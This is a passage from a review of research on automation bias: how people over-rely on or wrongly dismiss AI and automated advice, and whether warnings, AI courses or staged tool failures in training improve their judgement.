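Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. The more experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI's estimates. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest figures on experience. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next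 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right. A manager who looked only at those cases would have missed that the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to answer correctly when the advice was wrong. Even they got more than half of those cases wrong. These rates do not carry over to a hospital, let alone a refinery, because the researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a tool in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result.

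People make the same mistakes with human advice. The same review describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. Some of what looks like automation bias may be the difficulty people have in setting aside any adviser's answer once they have heard it.

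### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduces the newest term for over-reliance, "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The paper contrasts this with "cognitive offloading", in which people hand over a task strategically, as they do with a calculator. In three experiments, a total of 1,372 people solved seven short puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

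Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those with it also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77% compared with 65%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

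The 79.8% figure may overstate the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so many participants who "followed" it may have already believed the answer. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is much smaller. The group with the chatbot still did slightly better overall, at roughly 51%, because the chatbot was right about half the time.

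The experiments also could not observe surrender directly. The term implies that people accepted the answer without thinking, but Shaw and Nave counted every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. That includes people who read the explanation carefully and missed the flaw. In the spacecraft simulator, where the researchers could see what people had looked at, missing a flaw and copying an answer without thinking turned out to be different problems.

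The third experiment is more useful for designing training. Some participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2% compared with 87.6%). The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers, the rough gauge of discrimination used earlier, was about 35 points, compared with about 8 in the control group.

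The same participants also got much better at the puzzles they had to solve without the chatbot, scoring 64.2% compared with 42.4%. It seems they were working out the answers and could therefore recognise a wrong one. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback was responsible, because participants got either both or neither. It also leaves open how much of the improvement would carry over to a tool that is wrong once in 50 times, where feedback would rarely reveal a mistake.

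A 30-second time limit barely changed how often people followed wrong answers they had asked for (72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit), but it made their overrides less accurate. Operators gain little from suspecting the advice if they have no time to work out an alternative. In the combined data from all three experiments, hurried participants who received a wrong answer replaced it with the right one in only 6.2% of cases and with another wrong one in 13.8%.

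Advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)* reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. The AI in that study was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a more accurate one. The effect matters in operations because admitting uncertainty often prompts a technician to take another reading or call a colleague.

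### False alarms

Under-reliance can develop through the reverse of the first feedback loop. An operator ignores an alarm that turns out to be false, and nothing happens. After enough repetitions, the operator stops looking into alarms at all. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. Wickens and colleagues note that, in alerting systems, false alarms harm the way people work with the automation more than misses do, although the consequences of a missed fault might suggest the opposite.

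*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an outside evaluation of a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals had already installed. About 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right nearly nine times in ten. But with 12% of alerts real, answering them all is worthwhile if missing a real case does more than about seven times as much harm as answering a false alert, and with sepsis it surely does. The nurse, however, experiences the false alerts one at a time and may never learn which of the dismissed alerts were real.

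Operators can also dismiss a true alarm because they have a plausible explanation for it. On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline run by the Canadian company Enbridge burst near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Alarms sounded in the control room, but the staff attributed them to column separation, a pocket of vapour that can form in a pipeline when the pressure drops. They restarted the line twice. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, more than 17 hours passed before anyone dealt with the break, and the two restarts accounted for 81% of the roughly 840,000 gallons of oil released. The control room learned of the spill when a gas-company worker telephoned.

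The staff interpreted their alarms rather than simply ignoring them. Their interpretation was plausible because a pocket of vapour and a large leak can produce similar pressure and volume readings. That similarity also made the interpretation hard to dislodge. If both explanations predict more alarms, then more alarms cannot help anyone choose between them. Choosing requires evidence that would be expected under only one of the explanations, such as a report from someone standing beside the pipe.

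### Visible errors and first answers

A single memorable mistake can reduce users' trust in an aid more than it should. Shaw and Nave cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to use an algorithm less after seeing it err. In the spacecraft simulator, one failure lowered trust as much as about 20 correct diagnoses restored it. An aid that is right 95% of the time makes one mistake in every 20 recommendations on average, so if the same ratio held at work, users' trust would barely recover from one mistake before the next.

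Lower trust was useful in that experiment because it led students to check more thoroughly. It becomes under-reliance when users reject advice instead of checking it, and Reichenbach and colleagues did not report how often their students rejected correct diagnoses. The kind of mistake also seems to affect trust. Manzey and colleagues cite work by Madhavan and colleagues showing that trust falls when an aid fails at something its users find easy. Language models are especially likely to lose trust this way because their abilities are uneven. An engineer who sees an assistant get a unit conversion wrong may then reject its sound analysis of a vibration fault.

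Users can also reject right advice because they have already made up their minds, even if they have never seen the aid fail. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice they are given, when moving halfway would usually be more sensible if the adviser means well and has reached its estimate independently. The pathologists in their study moved about halfway on average, but rarely far enough to cross the 25% line when the AI's estimate was on the other side, whether the AI was right or wrong.

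This reluctance may explain a result that *Augmentation or erosion?* reports from a trial with 50 physicians. Those who could consult GPT-4 on difficult written cases had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impressions, or may have written poor prompts, but they tested neither explanation.

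Experience protects against wrong advice, but it may also make this kind of under-reliance worse. Rosbach and colleagues found that experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI's estimates, and this finding covered good and bad estimates together. An experienced user who gives every recommendation less weight will resist more of the wrong ones but also benefit less from the right ones.

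## Warnings and courses about AI in general

The cheapest way to train people who use decision aids is to tell them what can go wrong. A warning can be a single sentence on a screen, and a course on AI in general can serve a whole company, whichever tools its departments use. Such training may explain how AI systems work, why they make mistakes and what automation bias is, but it gives users no practice with a particular tool's failures.

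Skitka describes an early test of this kind of teaching, which her team ran with 144 students working alone or in pairs. It used the same flight simulation as the experiment described earlier, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. The researchers told all the students that the aid could be wrong. They also told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another group that they must. They taught a third group about automation bias, explaining that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them. They also told this group to check every instruction.

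Participants who were told they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those ordered to check and 2.59 for those taught about the bias. The group taught about the bias therefore made about a third fewer of these commission errors than the group given the basic briefing, but still followed more than four in ten wrong instructions. Skitka reports that it also did better than the group that was only ordered to check. That comparison is less certain because the difference was 0.72 of an error, while scores within each group typically varied by about two, and each group had only about 32 individuals or pairs.

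Telling participants to check had no reliable effect by itself. Neither did showing half of them the word "Verify" beside every instruction, or adding a second person to help watch the gauges. Automation bias also persisted in a parallel simulator study with two-person crews of professional pilots.

None of the briefings reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. That makes sense if a lesson about bias works by making people suspicious of what the aid tells them, because when the aid misses an event, it gives them no message to doubt.

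This is further evidence that training can reduce automation bias, though Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent it altogether. A one-third reduction in commission errors is worthwhile when it requires only a better briefing.

Researchers studying other biases in judgement have reached much the same conclusion. In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) found that warning people about a bias is not enough to remove it, but that training with feedback on their own decisions has had some success. In one study they describe, people doing a simulated intelligence analysis gave too much weight to the information they had received first. A warning and a reminder of how old each item was helped them weigh recent information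 better but did not remove the bias.

Mosier and colleagues also describe a flight-simulation experiment in which students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. They checked the aid more often and took no longer to respond. Accountability may have reduced omission errors where teaching did not because it gave students a reason to watch the gauges even when the aid gave no alert.

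### When a warning works

A much simpler warning had a larger effect in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. The right answer depended only on which colour was in the majority, and participants first had to show in practice trials that they could judge this correctly.

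An AI then suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 mix of colours. In the first experiment, some of the 175 university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 adults recruited online read that AI can help reduce human error. Half of them also read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased and make wrong recommendations.

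The last column of the table covers pictures with the opposite 60–40 mix, which were similarly difficult but on which the AI was right.

| What participants read about the AI | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| **Second experiment** | | |
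| It can reduce human error | 30% | 6% |
| It can also be biased and wrong | 17% | 6% |

The second experiment gives the firmer result. A two-sentence warning cut errors on the misleading pictures by more than 40%, without increasing errors when the AI was right. The benefit lasted after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had read the warning then misjudged about 14% of that type of picture, compared with 28% for people who had not read it, so they had picked up less of the AI's mistake.

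The first experiment is weaker evidence for any particular wording. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error over accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group that read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. In a third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people who worked with the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

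The two-sentence warning had a large effect and the order to check in the flight simulation had little, possibly because the comparison groups had been told different things. Vicente and Matute compared people who had read a warning with people who had read nothing about errors. In Skitka's experiment, even the group with the basic briefing knew that the aid could be wrong, so the order to check was a second, stronger warning. The first warning may produce most of the effect. Many AI assistants already display a notice that they can make mistakes, so a company that repeats the message in a course should probably expect a smaller effect than Vicente and Matute found.

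The other likely reason is that checking was easy. Participants had only one task, and they could check the AI's answer by looking at the picture in front of them. The students in the flight simulation had to compare each instruction with a gauge or map while steering. Checking also took a lot of work in the spacecraft simulator, where some students accepted a false diagnosis despite both a warning and an order to check.

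### Trained users still follow wrong advice

A full course might do more than a warning. The most relevant trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's entry criteria, given in *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required the training to include hands-on practice.

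The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

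Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice containing planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, so they probably understate the damage in the three with errors. If the planted errors did no harm in the three cases where the advice was still right, the main score must have fallen by about 28 points in the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

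The trial can't show whether the course helped, because all 44 physicians had taken it. It compared the effects of good and bad advice only among trained physicians. Without the course, the planted errors might have lowered their scores by the same 14 points, or by 30. To find out, researchers would need to assign physicians at random to take the course or not, and then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

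We also can't attribute the whole 14-point gap to automation bias, although Qazi and colleagues do. The error-free advice probably helped some physicians reach diagnoses they would have missed alone. A physician in the other group who spotted a planted error and rejected the advice would have avoided the harm but still gone without that help. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the gap came from lacking good advice and how much from following bad advice.

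The trial shows that wrong advice could still mislead these physicians after 20 hours of general training. The researchers have since tested a behavioural nudge, given at the moment of decision, on 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

A classroom exercise with medical students has the same limitation. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a practice case with a chatbot. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. The weakest students gained the most, although they had the most room to improve. Every student was meant to have the lecture, so we can't tell whether more than 26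 would have become less accurate without it.

Hayden and colleagues also asked the students how much the AI had influenced them. Both the students who got worse and those who improved reported more influence than those whose accuracy did not change. The researchers infer that students could not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. But the question asked only about the amount of influence, so both groups could have answered accurately without knowing whether it was helpful. Stronger evidence for the inference is that 26 students changed to a worse answer when they could have kept their original one.

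Those 26 students needed to know how accurate both they and the AI were, but a lecture on AI can help them judge only the AI's accuracy. A technician may know that a diagnostic assistant invents part numbers without knowing how often their own first diagnosis is right. Technicians could record their diagnosis before seeing the assistant's and later see how both scored, but neither Hayden and colleagues nor Qazi and colleagues tested anything like this.

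### Is it training or selection?

Some of the most encouraging evidence for education about AI comes from the US Military Academy at West Point. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 of its cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, military technology and decision-making.

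Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice, which the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main comparison used only the easier pictures, where people could see enough to work out the right answer, and only advice attributed to an AI.

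Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong AI answer. They did so in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) for the public, but those totals include trials in which the AI was right. In a separate analysis limited to wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

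The paper also reports that cadets rejected right advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. Because the AI was right in only about half of the trials, these figures would mean that both groups rejected right advice roughly nine times in ten, which seems unlikely. The count probably includes people whose first answer was already right, because the paper defines following advice as switching to it and these people had no reason to switch. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the cadets under-relied on the AI.

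Even the clear difference in over-reliance may have little to do with what West Point teaches about AI. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice round compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two possible answers. People who can recognise the aircraft are less likely to abandon a right answer. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures give only a rough measure of skill.

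The groups also differed in other ways:

- West Point had selected the cadets for admission, and 59% of them had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public sample.
- The cadets were 72% male, and the public sample was 43% male.
- The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI assistants had become far more familiar.
- The cadets expect to command soldiers, so they may have taken a military exercise more seriously.

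Statistical adjustment can account for some of these differences, but not for admission standards or motivation. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that training caused the result. Comparing cadets at the start and end of an AI course would be more informative, especially if some took it a term later.

Kahn and colleagues found that people's background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, once they had accounted for which group each person belonged to. If knowledge of AI explained the difference, we might expect people who knew more about it to follow less wrong advice. The measure of background combined two quiz questions with how much people had heard about AI, used it and studied related subjects.

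That is evidence against a simple effect of knowledge, but it does not rule out a more complicated one. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey, which supplied the public sample, found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If over-reliance rises with a little knowledge and falls with more, a linear model could miss it. A short introductory course might then leave some users worse off than no course, though none of the studies here tested that directly.

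The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they said it was still in testing (4.6%). The public changed their answers almost equally often either way (11.7% and 11.4%). A course might try to teach the cadets' habit, because at work a tool's test record is usually some guide to how far to rely on it. In this experiment, though, the researchers made both kinds of adviser right equally often, so the description was no guide to accuracy.

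We also can't assume that the cadets' advantage will grow with experience. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than inexperienced ones in the mammography experiment described earlier, but Mosier and colleagues cite a study in which more experienced professional pilots showed more automation bias. They suggest that experts may see the pattern they expect in a display instead of reading what it shows.

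### Which knowledge changes behaviour

Knowing how often an aid is wrong seems to have little to do with resisting its errors. At the end of their first experiment, Vicente and Matute asked participants to estimate what percentage of the AI's recommendations had been wrong. The true figure was 16.7%. The people who had read nothing about accuracy came closest, with an average estimate of 22.3%, yet they had followed wrong advice most often. Those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27.3%, and those who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%.

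Users in Skitka's first experiment also underestimated the aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong instructions. If a course ends by asking "How often does this system make mistakes?", the people who score highest could therefore still go on accepting those mistakes. The same is probably true of questions about how neural networks learn or what a language model is, since AI background did not predict behaviour in the West Point study.

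Users can't tell from an overall error rate which recommendation to doubt. If a pump diagnosis is wrong 5% of the time, a technician who knows that figure has the same small reason to doubt every diagnosis. The more useful lessons in these experiments paired a warning about errors with a way to check for them. Skitka's students learned that people follow an aid even when the gauges contradict it, and they had gauges they knew to be accurate. Vicente and Matute's participants read that the AI could be wrong, then immediately began a task in which they could see the right answer for themselves.

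This explanation is partly a guess, because neither experiment varied how closely the lesson matched a check that users could make. But it gives course designers a reasonable way to choose material. A maintenance technician can easily learn the warning "Language models can invent facts" and repeat it in a test. The instruction "Before you order a part, look up the assistant's part number in the manufacturer's catalogue" gives the technician a way to act on that warning. It is also easier to test, because a supervisor can see whether the technician opened the catalogue.

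### Whether warnings cause blanket distrust

A warning could reduce over-reliance simply by making users reject more recommendations, right or wrong. That did not happen in Vicente and Matute's experiments, where people with and without a warning made about the same number of errors when the AI was right. But the problem was easy to avoid in their task, because anyone who doubted a correct recommendation could confirm it by looking at the picture. An operator who doubts a model's prediction of when a turbine blade will crack has no comparable way to check it.

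There is some evidence that information about an AI's errors can lower acceptance of its recommendations in general. Vicente and Matute describe experiments by Kim and Song that used a desert survival puzzle. People who knew the AI's performance, whether as "80% accuracy" or "a 20% error rate", trusted it less and were less likely to accept its recommendations than people who did not. Lower acceptance could be good or bad, depending on which recommendations they stopped accepting.

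The other studies do not settle the question. Skitka's group counted errors only on events where the aid failed. Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group. The West Point figures for rejecting correct advice probably include people who agreed with it.

The danger is greatest when an aid is accurate but its recommendations are hard to check. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. A course makes users uneasy enough to override 40 more than before, without teaching them which ones are likely to be wrong. On average, they will reject 38 right recommendations and two wrong ones. If they instead checked those 40 with a reliable instrument, they could catch the two errors and keep nearly all of the 38 right recommendations.

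Rejecting a correct recommendation can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A warning that computers make mistakes would not have helped the crew. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead.

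## Practice with a tool that fails

Users who have only heard that an aid can fail may still miss its first failure. Failure exposure is training in which users encounter its failures, real or staged. A trainer might load a wrong diagnosis into a pump-monitoring program, or disable one of its alarms, and let trainees discover the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists "known-wrong cases" as part of the training that people who oversee AI systems need.

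Ordinary practice does not have the same effect as practice with a tool that fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. That makes sense if the tool works every time, because each session then gives users another reason not to check it.

### The Berlin experiments

Much of the direct evidence comes from researchers in Berlin, who used the spacecraft life-support simulator described earlier. The aid normally raises an alarm and proposes a diagnosis. Operators can open the raw readings even when there is no alarm, which is the only way to find a fault the aid has missed.

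*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes the group's first test of exposing trainees to a diagnostic aid's failures, which Manzey, Bahner and Hueper reported in 2006. Some trainees encountered false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had encountered false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. A longer account from 2008, covering 24 participants, adds that their checking was still incomplete, and that the people who accepted a false diagnosis tended to be those who checked least.

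Bahner and colleagues then tried the other kind of failure, in which the aid raises no alarm. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the procedure. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second, they practised with the aid in three 20-minute sessions, which included ten faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. The aid caught all ten faults for half of the students and missed two for the rest. Students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each session the experimenter told them how they had done.

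The test followed the same day, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

The first time the tool missed a fault, eight of the ten students who had only been warned (80%) failed to notice it in time, compared with two of the eleven (18.2%) who had met missed faults in training. With groups this small, the true size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The second time, 22.2% of the warned group and 18.2% of the trained group failed to notice. The warned group had apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two in training. The advantage of training is that people meet the first failure, which most of them miss, where it can do no damage.

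Exposure did not protect students from the false diagnosis at the end. About 74% followed it, and the two groups hardly differed. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed, though about a fifth had. Students who caught the error had checked more from the start. On the first nine faults, when the aid was right, they opened 89% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 49% for those who later accepted the false diagnosis.

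### Separate failures for each function

Together, the two Berlin comparisons suggest that people learn to distrust the function they have seen fail but keep using the other as before.

| Failure met in training | Watching the readings when no alarm was on | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses | No increase | More thorough |
| Missed faults | More (19.1 readings opened a minute, against 14.4) | No difference |

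Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function of the aid. A trainee on a refinery advisory program would need to see at least one fault that raises no alarm and one alarm that gives the wrong cause. For a programmer, the equivalents would be a security flaw that the scanner misses and a suggested patch that fixes the wrong thing. False alarms would need their own practice, but Bahner and colleagues did not include them.

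The evidence for this separation has some gaps. The result in the table's upper middle cell came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers did not expose one group to both kinds of failure. An earlier study by Muir and Moray found the opposite, that distrust of one function spreads to others. It is also unclear what exposure changed. The exposed students opened more readings, but the students who caught the first missed fault had not opened reliably more than those who overlooked it. Exposure may have taught students what to look for, or the groups may have been too small to show a link between opening more readings and catching the fault.

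An experiment published in 2016 supports the Berlin conclusion. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a process-control simulator. For some, the automation always worked; for others, it misdiagnosed faults; and for the rest, it missed faults. A week later, all faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the automation misdiagnosed one.

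In the same test, misdiagnoses caused many more errors than missed faults. A trainer who has time to cover only one kind of failure should therefore probably use misdiagnoses, at least for an aid of this type. The later Berlin experiment with 88 students suggests that such practice can prevent errors as well as improve checking.

Bahner and colleagues found no sign that some people are careful users in general, who could be identified with one test. Students who followed the false diagnosis had watched the readings between alarms as closely as those who caught it, and had missed about as many faults that set off no alarm. With 23 people, a modest link between the two kinds of checking could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, an operator who reliably spots faults without an alarm has not shown that they also check diagnoses.

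### Telling trainees that the tool was wrong

Users can learn from a tool's failure only if they find out about it. In the life-support simulator, a wrong repair leaves the fault in place, so the operator has a chance to notice. If a language model wrongly explains why a compressor trips, the user may never find out.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. In their third experiment, undergraduates answered questions about science, logic and probability. Some then discussed four of the questions with a language model that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On a fifth question, the model argued against a right answer they were very sure of.

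| The model's record on the first four questions | Gave up the right answer, with feedback | Gave up the right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answer after each conversation became much harder to mislead if the model had been wrong in those conversations. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row gave students no measurable protection, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Practising only with a tool that works is also risky. After four correct answers, with feedback after each, two-thirds of the students let the model argue them out of something they knew (left column).

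A trainer who stages a failure has to reveal it, preferably while the trainee still remembers the decision. It would make sense to show at the same time which reading contradicted the aid, since some students in the Berlin simulator opened every necessary reading and still accepted a false diagnosis. Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues tested whether pointing out the contradictory reading helps.

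### How many failures

A few failures seem enough to change users' behaviour. In the Berlin experiments, one false diagnosis or two missed faults had a clear effect.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants predicted each result before seeing it, then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

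If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, a turn with it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. That is a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only six. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may also have doubted their own skill. But it suggests that people respond to extra failures less than the drop in value would justify. Whether the failures came on easy or hard diagrams also made no reliable difference, although earlier research found that people lose more trust in an aid that fails at something easy.

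Including many failures in a short course can also lead trainees to overestimate how often the tool is wrong. But if a tool is wrong once in 200 recommendations, a trainee would have to work through about 600 to have a 95% chance of meeting even one error. A course that fits into an afternoon must make errors much more common than they are at work.

The earlier pump example shows what this could cost. Suppose the aid is wrong 5% of the time when it recommends keeping a pump running, and the technician's best policy is to check each recommendation, at an average total cost of $795. A technician who took a course in which half of the advice was wrong, and who expects the same error rate on the job, would shut the pump down every time, at an average cost of $4,750. A course with one wrong recommendation in five would do no harm here, because checking is the best policy at both a 20% and a 5%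 error rate. But if the aid were wrong only 0.5% of the time, the same course would lead the technician to check everything, and each check would lose about $240 on average.

The experiment with missed faults could not have shown this problem. The aid missed two of 10 faults in training and two of 14 in the test, so students who expected frequent failures were right.

Trainers can tell trainees that the course contains far more errors than the real tool makes, and give them the real rate if anyone has measured it. They can also end the course with a long run of mostly correct recommendations, so that trainees practise accepting good advice. Both precautions are sensible, but they are guesses, because none of these experiments compared courses with and without them.

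### Better judgement or less trust

Users who have watched an aid fail may get better at recognising its errors, or they may simply trust it less. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that when users initially disagreed with an AI, over-reliance was highest at very high trust and under-reliance was highest at low trust. These correlations don't prove that changing someone's trust would change their errors, but they give no reason to expect that lowering everyone's trust would improve decisions overall.

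The most direct test of exposing users to a modern AI tool's failures found no benefit. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI gave its verdict on each review and highlighted the words that most influenced it. Participants judged ten reviews, did a training exercise and then judged ten more. The AI was right about eight of the ten reviews in each set.

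The exercise used eight more reviews, and the AI was wrong on four of them. Participants in three of the four groups had to judge whether the AI's verdict was right and fix its highlighting, and they got immediate feedback. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. The table shows the average results for the three trained groups.

| Measure | Before | After |
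|---|---|---|
| Final decision correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

If exposure had only made people warier, the last figure should have risen as the one above it fell. Both fell, so there is no sign here that people got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The exercise may not have caused the decline, though, because the changes did not differ reliably between the trained groups and the untrained one. Participants took about 51 minutes on average, and some may just have got tired.

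The participants' own estimates don't fit well with He and colleagues' suggestion that seeing the AI's weaknesses early put people off it. The trained groups had underestimated the AI from the start. Before the exercise, they thought it had been right on about six reviews in ten, and they thought about the same afterwards. Over the whole experiment, participants switched to the AI's answer in only 31% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it. Such users need help accepting good advice, and showing them four more of the AI's mistakes was unlikely to provide it.

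The task also differed from process control in how well users could check the tool's advice. The students in Berlin had learned to diagnose faults by hand and could open readings that showed whether a diagnosis was correct. Someone who suspects that a hotel review is fake has no comparable reading to check. Exposure to failures may help users tell good recommendations from bad ones when they have a good independent check and know how to use it. Otherwise, it may have little effect or make them less likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. This would explain the results so far, but none of these studies varied the quality of the check while keeping the training the same.

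The first experiment by Jones and colleagues shows how people can learn that an adviser is unreliable without getting better at judging what it says. Students received feedback after each conversation and rated fairly accurately how often the model had been wrong. On the last question, which they had been unsure about, the model argued for a true answer with some students and a false one with others. It persuaded 76% of the first group and 82% of the second. Students' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

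One result from that experiment favours mixing right and wrong advice. Students who had met a model that was right half the time responded more to the truth of its final argument than students whose model had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues advise caution about this result because they found no overall advantage for true claims. It is still plausible, because trainees whose tool is always wrong can succeed by rejecting every recommendation without examining it.

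In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, by contrast, people given feedback and a small payment got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because they could work out the answers themselves, as the Berlin students could.

### Timing and realism

People tend to trust an AI tool at first. Students in a study by Jones and colleagues relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, though the researchers had expected them to doubt it initially and rely on it more as it performed well. The students' reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. This is a reason to stage failures before trainees use the tool unsupervised.

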